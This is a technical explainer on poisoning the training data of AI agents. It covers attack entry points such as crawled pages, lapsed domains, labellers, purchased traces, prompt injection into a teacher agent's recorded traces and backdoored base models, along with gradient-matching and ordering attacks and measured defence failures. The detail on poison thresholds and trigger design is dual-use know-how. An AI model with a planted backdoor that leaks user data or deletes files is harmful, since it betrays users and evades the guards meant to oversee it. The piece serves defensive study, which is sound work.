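# Poisoned training data in AI agents: white-box access, active and passive degradation, and detection

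## How an AI agent is trained and what poisoning its data means

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants false, altered or harmful examples in the data a machine-learning system learns from. The attacker does not need to alter the finished model, because training builds the fault into it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Work on poisoning spam filters followed in 2008, and the first attack that made an image classifier respond to a planted visual signal came in 2017.

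An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as commands, clicks or tool calls, and acts on their results over several steps. For example, an employee might ask an agent that manages files on a company's server how many files a folder holds. The model writes a command to list the folder, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the output. The model then writes a second command to count the entries, reads the number and replies. The record of the run, including the instruction, actions and observations, is called a trace, and developers reuse traces in bulk as training data. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) poisoned agents of this kind. The file agent has permission to delete the folder, so a fault it learns in training can do more harm than a chatbot's bad answer.

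### From web text to a working agent

Developers build the model behind such an agent in stages, each using a different kind of data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. The training software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the text the model has just processed slightly more probable. The file agent's knowledge of folders and commands comes from the manuals, forum answers, and other people's scripts in that text.

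*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a pretraining corpus of 25 trillion tokens for an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA. Closed developers publish less detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text across all training stages. It lists as sources Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own crawler, private third-party datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the same size range and also lists datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where the public shares code, models and data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for OLMo 2, an older family of open models, whose training data consisted of filtered web pages, academic papers, mathematical pages and proofs, Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. The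 models trained on four to six trillion tokens of this mix, depending on their size.

A pretrained model can continue a text about deleting files, but it performs poorly as an agent. Some developers therefore add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining, that includes agent traces. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a recipe with 39.4 billion tokens of these traces. In an early snapshot of 859,176 traces, about one in seven had more than fifty model turns, so a single wrong command can appear among dozens of correct ones.

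In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of the job done well. These may come from people or from a stronger "teacher" model, as in *Orchard* (2026). The share of agent data can change within this stage. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), it rose from 5.7% of the tokens the model had to reproduce in the first phase to 68.9% in the last.

The model does not have to reproduce every token of a trace. *TrajLong* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as

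$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, m) = -\frac{1}{\sum_{t} m_t} \sum_{t} m_t \log p_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to it given everything before it, and $m_t$ is a switch: 1 if the token counts towards the loss, 0 if it serves only as context. Developers often set the switch to 0 for the user's request and for the output of tools, and to 1 for the model's own reasoning, commands and replies. The file agent thus learns which command to write after a given folder listing, without learning to write folder listings. This matters for poisoning. A string in a file name can shape what the agent learns to do next, even though the model never learns to produce that string.

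Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human judgements instead of worked examples. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. They might prefer a reply that asks before deleting something to one that deletes it at once. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, then adjusts the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers sometimes release reward models too, as NVIDIA did with the one used for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which it released together with the model's weights.

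The remaining stage is reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises in task environments. The developer sets up a disordered folder on an isolated copy of an operating system, has the model try to tidy it many times, and uses a program or another model to score the attempts. Training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. *psRL* (2026) describes repeated cycles that each begin with the model generating its own traces. The developer supplies the tasks, environments and scoring rules, which also count as training data because the model learns from an error in a scoring rule as effectively as from an error in a text. Automated pipelines now produce much of this material. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) turns open-source software into practice tasks for agents that work at a command line. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*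 (2026) attributes essentially all the gains from its later training stages to better data and environments, with no change to the training algorithm.

In practice, the training stages overlap. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines human-feedback training and automatically checked tasks in a single run, and its pipeline for financial research tasks sorts a teacher model's verified traces by difficulty into the fine-tuning pool or the reinforcement-learning pool. Use of finished products can also provide training data for later models. OpenAI may train on what people do in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, subject to their privacy settings, and Anthropic may use chats and coding sessions where users allow it. A bad trace can therefore spread beyond the dataset where it first appeared.

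### Contamination, poisoning and backdoors

Contamination is the presence of false, altered or harmful examples in training data, whether or not anyone put them there on purpose. Suppose the developer of the file agent collects a thousand traces for fine-tuning, and in twenty of them the recorded agent empties a backup folder while tidying up and then reports success. The data are contaminated even if a buggy script produced those twenty. If someone planted them so that the finished agent would do the same, the contamination is called poisoning. Ordinary quality filters may miss both accidental contamination and poisoning, because a trace can complete its task and still do damage along the way. The filter in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, for example, removed 8,935 traces, about 1% of the snapshot, and all but 16 of these were unfinished runs or repeated loops that ended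 in failure.

"Data contamination" usually means a different problem from poisoning, the leaking of test questions into training data, which inflates a model's scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later open model family, uses "decontamination" in an appendix to mean removing such questions, which can leave poisoned data in place.

The poison rate is the share of the training data that an attacker has poisoned. If 20 of 1,000 traces are poisoned, the rate is 2% by examples, but it could be far higher or lower by tokens, because some traces have one turn and others more than a hundred. The rate also depends on which training stage's data is counted. Wang and colleagues needed no more than 500 poisoned examples, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data in their main experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly warns against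 treating this result as evidence about poisoning a tiny share of a whole pretraining corpus.

A trigger is the input or condition that sets off a trained-in fault, such as a phrase in the request or a file with a certain name. A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger appears. To plant a backdoor in the file agent, an attacker writes traces in which the trigger comes just before the harmful command and leaves the other traces correct. The finished agent then counts and sorts files correctly, but empties the backup folder when the trigger phrase appears.

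A poisoned agent's attack success rate is the share of trials containing the trigger in which it does what the attacker intended. If it empties the backups in response to 90 of 100 requests that contain the phrase, the rate is 90%. Its clean performance is how well it does its tasks when no trigger is present. Wang and colleagues measured both on three open models that worked at a command line, where the harmful action was downloading a malicious program. They poisoned each model using two fine-tuning methods, AdaLoRA and QLoRA, which leave most of the weights unchanged, and measured clean performance as the percentage of correct steps.

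| Model | Clean performance, unpoisoned | Attack success, AdaLoRA | Clean performance, AdaLoRA | Attack success, QLoRA | Clean performance, QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 70.9 | 85.0 | 61.2 | 100.0 | 71.5 |
| AgentLM-7B | 66.8 | 85.0 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 68.3 |
| AgentLM-13B | 69.0 | 90.0 | 69.0 | 95.0 | 64.7 |

None of the six poisoned agents took the harmful action without the trigger. Five scored within five points of the unpoisoned model on clean tasks, and three of those scored slightly higher. The sixth, ChatGLM3-6B fine-tuned with AdaLoRA, lost almost ten points, though Wang and colleagues suggest that random variation between runs may explain such differences. Clean scores alone would have given a buyer little reason to suspect any of these agents.

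### What the attacker wants

Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal into availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning.

Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs until it is unusable. In the spam-filter attack of 2008, researchers added spam full of words from legitimate mail to the training data, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. A file agent damaged this way would miscount, open the wrong folders and abandon tasks, whatever the request.

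Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on a few cases the attacker chose in advance. The file agent might handle every folder properly except one company's payroll archive. In backdoor poisoning, the fault appears when the input contains a particular pattern, which the attacker can add to any input. NIST's taxonomy has a fourth heading, model poisoning, for attacks that alter the weights directly. This is a method more than a goal, and attackers can use it to plant either a targeted fault or a backdoor.

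NIST defined these categories for classifiers, which take one input and return one label, and they are harder to separate when a model writes text or acts. In their chapter on generative models, Vassilev and colleagues give as an example of targeted poisoning a model that gives bad answers to queries containing a particular trigger word. By the definition in their earlier chapter, that is a backdoor. The payroll archive is hard to classify for the same reason. The folder's name marks a target if the attacker merely knows that the folder exists, but it works as a trigger if he can create a folder of that name on any server he chooses.

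The division by goal also doesn't specify how a trigger reaches the agent, which is the basis for Wang and colleagues' split between active and passive attacks. Active degradation is a trained-in fault that appears when the attacker gives the agent the trigger. Passive degradation is one that appears without the attacker giving the agent any input, either because the trigger is in the agent's surroundings or because the fault needs no trigger.

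### What the attacker knows and what he can change

Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to test a defence against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about how the model was made but may be able to send it queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. If the file agent runs on a model whose developer has published the weights but kept the data private, an attacker who downloads the model has at least grey-box knowledge.

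Knowledge of a model is separate from control over it, and NIST's taxonomy lists control under its own heading. For generative models, it distinguishes the ability to insert or modify training data, to change the weights, to alter documents and web pages that the model will read in use, and to send queries. An auditor with read-only access to the file agent's training data, recipe and weights has white-box knowledge but no way to poison anything. A stranger who edits a public code repository that a crawler later copies controls a small part of the training data, and may never learn which model trained on it. For classifiers, the simplest poisoning method that Vassilev and colleagues describe is to give training examples the wrong labels, which is a black-box attack.

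Other writers do not distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues' attack assumes white-box access, by which they mean that the attacker fine-tunes the model himself and then persuades others to use the weights he releases. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a survey of 85 papers, defines a white-box attacker as one with access to weights, architecture and training information, and finds that persistent backdoors often require grey-box or white-box access. That finding is plausible for an attacker who tampers with the model directly, but less so for the stranger with the code repository, who needs only a way into the training data.

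White-box access means knowledge of the model's weights, training method and data. Anyone who makes a claim about it should state whether it also includes the ability to change them. Whoever protects the file agent needs a list of the people and systems that can read its training data, training method and weights, and another of those that can change them.

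## Finding where data can be contaminated while they are gathered

Most people who could change the file agent's training data work outside the company that trains it. They own websites, comment on other people's sites, maintain public datasets, label examples, sell traces, or control a file that a teacher agent happens to open. For each of these entry points, a defender needs to find out who can write to it, what an attacker must know beforehand, and what record the attack leaves. The next section covers insiders and attackers who calculate their poison from the model's gradients (the numbers that steer each training update), because both need deeper access.

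### Web crawls

A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and stores a copy of each page. Anyone who has a website, or can post on someone else's, can therefore add content to the data it collects. Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that attackers could get their examples into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways they could do it.

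One way to contaminate data while they are gathered is to change a page's content after a dataset's maintainer has listed the link. Large image datasets often consist only of web addresses and captions, because the images would take too much storage or raise copyright problems. Each user downloads the images from the listed addresses, perhaps years after the maintainer looked at them. By then some owners have let their domain names lapse, and anyone may buy those names and serve different images from the same addresses. The buyer needs to know only the published list. Carlini and colleagues found that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied. They tested the effect on a private copy of a dataset of 400 million images. Replacing 1,000 of them made the trained model give a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. The purchase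 leaves a date in the domain's registration record, and the new images differ from the ones the maintainer saw.

The other method is to edit a page just before it is copied. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers on its live site and instead publishes a complete copy twice a month. Volunteers revert much of the vandalism within minutes, but a false statement present when the page is copied stays in that copy. The copying software worked through the articles in numerical order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within half an hour when it would reach a given article. About a third of reversions took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits, and Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would lower these figures. The attacker needs the copying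 schedule, which was public, and leaves a timestamped entry in the article's edit history. Delaying each copy by a day and applying the corrections made in that time would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

Both results describe the datasets and procedures of 2022 and 2023, and neither followed poisoned text through the filters that developers apply after crawling. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did this for an attacker who owns no website and posts comments under other people's articles. They wrote the chance that such a comment ends up in the training data as

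$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

where each probability applies to pages that passed the step before. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections and found them on 3.4%. On saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers that carried the attacker's claim, then ran the released filters behind Olmo 3's training data. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rules on length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter 40.4% of the rest, and a quality classifier 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying the steps gives 0.13%.

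That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same corpus. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the final data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages picked at random or, on the same figures, about 6,300 pages with comment sections. But the 3.4% is probably too high, because it counts every page with visible comments as open to the attacker. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages (23%) had a form that accepted comments without an account, and a saved page does not show what protection the site has against bots.

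The commenter does not need to know which pages a crawler will visit. He can test his text against the released filters before posting, but this seems to help little. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments using the filters' results, the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. He leaves a dated comment, and perhaps an account name or network address in the logs of a site whose owner has no duty to the AI developer. The developer can still compare successive crawls of the same page and treat new comments with more suspicion. Advertisements also put outsiders' content on many sites, but they proved a poor route. None of the more than one million advertising slots in the crawled pages held a text advertisement, because the browser fetches the content only after the page opens.

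An attacker who gets poisoned text into the training data may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included claims favouring one company over a rival. When 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's company in 63.7% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank to 53.6% against 51.3%. These models were small and did not act as agents, so the study is better evidence about whether attackers can access the data than about the harm they can do.

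Some site owners already serve false material to crawlers on purpose. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools built by opponents of AI, including Poison Fountain, which generates fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. Site owners forward crawlers' requests to the service, whose operator decides what the crawlers receive and can change it for every participating site at once. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three sources of generated text in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. They also found that FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, included a page captured in 2025 from a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense.

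The captures show that deployed tools, not just researchers' simulations, can get material into a public archive, though the amounts are tiny and the tools' own developers ran all three sources. Poison Fountain generates a new text for each request, so model developers cannot search their data for a known copy. They have to identify the poisoned text by the address and date in the crawl records, which they lose if their pipeline keeps only the text.

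### Public datasets

When an agent is trained on a public dataset, the dataset's maintainers and contributors can also change the training data. If the dataset is a list of links, anyone who owns a listed domain can change the content there after the list is released. Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset they studied, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs of earlier poisoning. The only suspicious domain belonged to a domain dealer who answered every request with an advertisement.

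The maintainer can prevent such substitutions by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The user then discards any download whose hash does not match. Six of the datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers, but the check also rejects harmless files, since websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. Hashes also cannot reveal whether a file was already poisoned when the maintainer hashed it.

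The file agent learns more from public code than from pictures. Anyone with an account on a code-sharing site can be the attacker, and needs to know only that developers collect code there. Zhang and colleagues hand-checked 164 code samples from Poison Fountain and found a defect in 109 of them, mostly misused programming interfaces and broken logic. The public filters behind StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. These filters check whether code is well formed, not whether it does what it appears to do. The comparison assumes that someone uploads the bad code to public repositories, which an existing tool automates. An uploader leaves an account name and a dated history of changes, so if a dataset records the repository and version of each file, a developer can remove everything from one account.

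### Hired labellers and purchased traces

Labellers add to the training data through the tasks the developer gives them. A labeller who compares answers to train the reward model could choose the harmful answer whenever a request contains a certain phrase. This requires the labelling instructions and a phrase that users will later include in their requests, but no knowledge of the model. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 examples from a published attack of this type, each paired with its clean original, through their web filters. The rates at which the poisoned and clean versions passed differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because the filters check a document's form and the poison is in the labeller's choice of answer.

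Labelling by hired workers can leave the best record of any entry point, because developers can store the worker's identity and the time with every label. They can then give several workers the same items, look for one who disagrees in a consistent pattern, and remove that worker's labels. They can't do this later if they keep only the majority label for each item.

A developer who buys agent traces from a vendor may not know who or what produced each one unless the contract requires the vendor to disclose it. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) list human annotators and outside vendors among the sources of agent traces. They tested three entry points: poisoned traces from an outside provider, a base model that already contains a backdoor, and a poisoned environment in which a teacher agent records its traces.

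The tests used two benchmarks. τ-Bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, where the agent calls tools to look up or change orders and bookings. In WebArena, the agent carries out tasks on websites built to resemble real ones. In nearly all the tests, the harmful action was to send the user's details or current goal to an outside server. Task success was the share of tasks the agent completed.

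An attacker who supplies traces needs to know what the agent's observations look like and which actions it can take, since a badly formed command would teach the agent nothing useful, but he needs no access to weights or gradients. On τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned traces to about 4,000 clean ones. Adding 40 had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 (a poison rate of 2.5% by examples) gave 97.1%. On WebArena, where an example is a single observation with the action that followed, 225 poisoned examples among 45,000 were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. A small trial with a few dozen poisoned traces could therefore look reassuring even though a few dozen more would implant the backdoor.

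Larger models were not more resistant to the attack. At a poison rate of 5% on τ-Bench, attack success was 47.0% for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The wording of the trigger mattered more than model size. On WebArena at the same poison rate, a 100-token trigger in natural language worked in 98.2% of tasks, while one made of random-looking identifiers worked in 8.4%. A reviewer who looks only for random-looking strings would therefore miss the triggers that agents learn most easily.

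### Traces recorded from a teacher agent

When the developer records a teacher agent at work, anyone who controls a web page, file or tool output that the teacher reads can influence the data without editing the dataset directly. The attacker uses an ordinary prompt injection, planting an instruction in that content. When the teacher follows the instruction, the harmful step enters the recorded trace, and the student agent learns it in fine-tuning. The attacker must know or guess what the teacher will open and what wording it will follow.

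On τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues put the instruction in the output of a tool that appeared to keep compliance records, which poisoned 200 of 4,000 traces (5%). For WebArena, they hid it in web pages that the teacher visited, which poisoned 1,242 of about 54,000 examples (2.3%). Fine-tuning raised the share of tasks in which the students followed the same instruction from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to 91.7% on WebArena. Because the students sometimes followed it before fine-tuning, training accounts for much of the effect but not all. The tests used the complete planted instruction as the trigger, so they show that a student can learn to follow that instruction far more reliably. This is a weaker result than a backdoor that needs only an innocent-looking phrase.

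Developers usually screen recorded traces by keeping the runs that ended with the right result. Suppose the teacher has to count the files in a folder, and one file contains planted text telling agents to send the folder's access list to an outside address. The teacher opens the file, sends the list, counts the files and reports the correct number. The filter keeps the trace because the number matches the expected one. In fine-tuning, the student learns to send the list when it reads such text.

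The harmful step passes a success filter because it does not interfere with the task. Boisvert and colleagues also tried a backdoor that sent the web agent to the attacker's own site. It worked in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of them, so a success filter would discard most runs like these. Judging more than the final result does not necessarily help. In the WebArena collection, one model described the goal of each run and another rated whether the steps made sense for that goal, and the 1,242 poisoned examples passed both.

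Reinforcement learning that rewards only task completion can have the same weakness. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned τ-Bench agent this way for three rounds on 200 clean tasks. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success stayed between 99.6% and 99.7%. They attribute the attack's persistence to a reward that ignores harmful steps. However, the trigger never appeared in these tasks, so even a reward that penalized leaks would have had few to penalize.

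This entry point is the most likely to leave evidence in the dataset itself, because the planted text is part of what the teacher observed. That evidence is lost if the developer deletes observations to save space. The environment's logs may also show who uploaded the file or changed the page.

### Base models that already contain a backdoor

A developer who downloads a base model also inherits any contamination from its earlier training. The attacker in this case is whoever publishes the weights. They need a rough idea of what developers will use the model for, and they leave behind an uploader's account and a file that others can inspect.

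Boisvert and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on clean examples removes such a backdoor, using models they had trained with poison rates of 50% on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench after up to 5,000 clean examples. It stayed at 100% on WebArena, even though the new data were a clean version of the poisoned set. The share of poison in these models' training data was far higher than 100 bad traces in 4,000, so the results do not show whether a backdoor planted with less poison would last as well.

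### How the tested defences did

Boisvert and colleagues used four guard models (language models that flag harmful content in text) to check the training data. Each cell below gives the percentage of poisoned examples the guard caught, followed by the percentage of clean ones it flagged by mistake.

| Guard model | Supplied traces, τ-Bench | Supplied traces, WebArena | Teacher's traces, τ-Bench | Teacher's traces, WebArena |
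|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| AprielGuard | 4.3 / 6.3 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 9.7 / 6.5 | 69.3 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0 / 0.2 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8 / 51.8 | 7.5 / 9.3 | 20.8 / 50.3 | 6.6 / 6.0 |

Only AprielGuard on the teacher's web traces helped much, and it still left more than 370 poisoned examples in the data. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that these would be enough to compromise the agent. This is plausible because, in the supplied-trace test, the attack first had an effect at 225 poisoned examples and almost always worked at 454.

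GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean customer-service traces because such conversations normally contain addresses and card numbers. Its 20.8% detection rate on the teacher's traces counts only flags that identified the planted text. Discarding every flagged trace might remove more of the poison, but would also remove about half of the clean data.

Two guards that monitored the finished agent as it ran did no better. On τ-Bench, the students trained on the teacher's traces still leaked data in every task with either guard running. On WebArena, attack success was 91.7% without a guard, 84.6% with LlamaFirewall and 92.7% with Granite Guardian. Boisvert and colleagues attribute these failures to the guards checking each input or output separately. Sending data to a server is often legitimate, and only the user's request and the agent's earlier steps show when it is not.

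For the backdoored base models, the researchers tested Watch the Weights, a method that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, extracts the main directions of change, and flags tasks that activate those directions to an unusual degree. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of clean τ-Bench tasks and 100% of clean WebArena tasks, so it would give a developer almost no information about which tasks to distrust. The false alarms occurred because the clean examples used to define normal activation differed too much from the real tasks.

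### The entry points of one agent

Suppose a company builds the file agent on a downloaded open model whose pretraining data came from web crawls. It adds a public dataset of command-line traces, hires twelve people to compare answers, and buys 1,000 traces from a vendor. It records another 4,000 traces from a teacher agent working on copies of the company's shared folders, which include files that customers sent in. The teacher's traces deserve attention first, because a stranger can contaminate them by sending one file, and the company controls how it records them. It can do least about the crawled text, which another developer has already gathered and filtered.

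| Entry point | Who can write to it | What he must know | Record he leaves | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text behind the base model | Site owners, commenters, buyers of lapsed domains | That crawlers visit the page | Address and crawl date, edit history or domain purchase, mostly in other people's hands | Prefer a model whose developer documents its sources |
| Downloaded base model | Whoever publishes or re-uploads the weights | Roughly what buyers will use the model for | Uploader's account, the file and its hash | Download from the original developer and check the hash |
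| Public dataset of traces | Maintainers and contributors | The command format the agent uses | Contributor's account and version history | Fix one version, store its hash and review later changes |
| Hired labellers | Any of the twelve | The labelling instructions and a phrase likely to recur | Worker's identity and time for each label, if the company stores them | Give several workers the same items and compare them |
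| Purchased traces | The vendor's staff and subcontractors | The command format and the agent's purpose | Batch number and invoice, and the origin of each trace if the contract requires it | List every deletion and outside address in the traces and ask what each is for |
| Teacher's traces | Any customer who sends a file, and anyone who controls a tool the teacher uses | What the teacher will open and what wording it obeys | The planted text in the trace, and the upload log | Cut off outside network access, keep all observations and check every action as well as the final answer |

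## Working out what white-box access to training adds

A customer who sends the company a file can plant text in the file agent's training data, but he cannot see which traces the company keeps, how it trains on them or how it tests the result. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) calls this "contributing", the ability to add to a dataset without reading it. It is the weakest of the four kinds of write access the paper distinguishes, but it is enough for some backdoor attacks. The company's engineers, the cloud service that runs its training jobs and the developer who publishes its base model all have more access.

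An attacker with deeper access may be able to use the model's gradients to compute poisoned examples, choose the order of the training examples, alter the rewards or the loss, and study the company's filters and tests. The attacker needs only information to study the filters, but must control the training software to change the order or the rewards. An attacker with that control may need to know very little about the model.

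| | Outsider who contributes data | Engineer on the data team | Compromised training service | Publisher of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit poison to gradients | Only on a substitute model | Yes, if he can read the weights | Yes | Yes, in his own training |
| Choose the order of examples | No | Only if he controls the data loader | Yes | Yes, in his own training |
| Alter rewards or the loss | No | Only if he can edit the training code | Yes | Yes, in his own training |
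| See filters and tests | Only published ones | Usually | Those that run on its machines | His own, but not the buyer's |

Wang and colleagues put their attacker, the publisher, in the last column. He loses control when the company starts its own fine-tuning, so the fault he planted has to survive training he can't see or change.

### Poison calculated from gradients

The attackers in the previous section planted readable examples or instructions for the behaviour they wanted. An attacker with a copy of the model can search for the most damaging examples instead. Researchers write this search as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

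$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; H\big(\theta^{*}(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, D \cup P)$$

Here $D$ is the clean data, $P$ is the poison, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of poisons the attacker can use, such as any 40 traces that complete their tasks. The expression on the right is the developer's ordinary training, which finds the weights $\theta^{*}$ that best fit all the data. The expression on the left is the attacker's problem, which is to find the permitted poison whose trained model scores highest on some measure of harm $H$. This could be the error rate on all tasks for availability poisoning, or the attack success rate for a backdoor.

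To solve this exactly, the attacker would need to know how a small change to one poisoned example alters the final weights. He would have to follow that change through every update of the training run, revise the poison, and start again. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes this as intractable for deep networks. An earlier approximation, MetaPoison, followed the change through only two updates, using 24 models at different stages of training. By the count in *Witches' Brew*, it still took as much computation as 8,893 epochs of normal training, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

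Their own method, gradient matching, is far cheaper. A gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and each training update moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. If the attacker could add the example he really wants the model to learn, its gradient would push the model towards the fault. Gradient matching finds other, harmless-looking examples whose gradient points the same way. The attacker takes a model already trained on clean data, holds its weights fixed, and adjusts the poison to minimise

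$$\mathcal{B}(P) = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{goal}} \cdot g_{P}}{\lVert g_{\text{goal}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{P} \rVert}$$

where $g_{\text{goal}}$ is the gradient for the chosen input paired with the wrong answer, and $g_P$ is the summed gradient of the poisoned examples. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two, so $\mathcal{B}$ is zero when they point in exactly the same direction. When the developer later trains on the poison, the updates that fit it also teach the fault.

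The attacker calculates this match for one set of weights, but the weights change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues prove that training on the poison also lowers the attacker's loss if the two gradients stay aligned and the updates are small enough, but they cannot guarantee the alignment. In their tests, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned images, but turned negative after the first phase of training on clean images.

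They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They slightly altered 0.05% of the images and left every label correct. A newly trained network then misclassified the attacker's chosen picture 80% of the time. Calculating the poison for ImageNet took less than four hours on a graphics processor (GPU), compared with an estimated 500 GPU-days or more for MetaPoison.

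The attacker in these tests knew the network's architecture but not its starting weights or the order of its training data. Further experiments show how much it helps to know other details of the training process. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack always succeeded when the developer trained on the images unchanged. When the developer randomly shifted, cropped and flipped them, as is common, the success rate fell to 32.5%. It rose to 91.3% when the attacker included the same alterations in his calculation.

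The poison's success also depended on the network's architecture. On a benchmark of 100 cases, poison calculated on one type of network succeeded 45% of the time against the same type, 36% against a similar type and 8% against a third. When the attacker calculated it on six models covering all three types, the success rates were 49%, 38% and 35%. An outsider can therefore make up for some missing knowledge with extra computation. Against Google's Cloud AutoML service, whose models the attacker could not inspect, the attacker's label was among the top five predictions in all five runs but came first in only one.

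Text is harder to adjust than an image because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) worked around this by optimising the probability of each possible token at each position, then sampling tokens from those probabilities. They wanted to help dataset owners discover who had trained on their data, so they taught models a meaningless response to a meaningless prompt, neither of which appeared in the training data. The models had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

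A defender who searches the data for a harmful command may therefore find nothing, even if the model has learned it. But the evidence for such an attack on language models is still weak. Bouaziz and colleagues checked whether the response's tokens appeared among the model's most probable predictions, up to the top 20. The result was extremely unlikely to be chance, which shows that the poison had an effect, but not that a model would write the response. Inserting the prompt and response directly into the data worked better. The attacker also needed the developer's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a clean model trained in a similar way. The optimised text was so unnatural that a standard quality classifier rated all of it as low quality.

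### Attacks that change only the order

Developers normally shuffle their training data, then divide it into batches and update the weights after each batch. The shuffling matters because an update changes the weights at which the model computes the next gradient. For $N$ batches and a step size $\eta$, the weights after one epoch are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j} g_j + \eta^2 \sum_{j} \sum_{k<j} H_j \, g_k$$

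where $g_j$ is the gradient of batch $j$ at the starting weights, and $H_j$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with those that came before it, so whoever chooses the order can change it.

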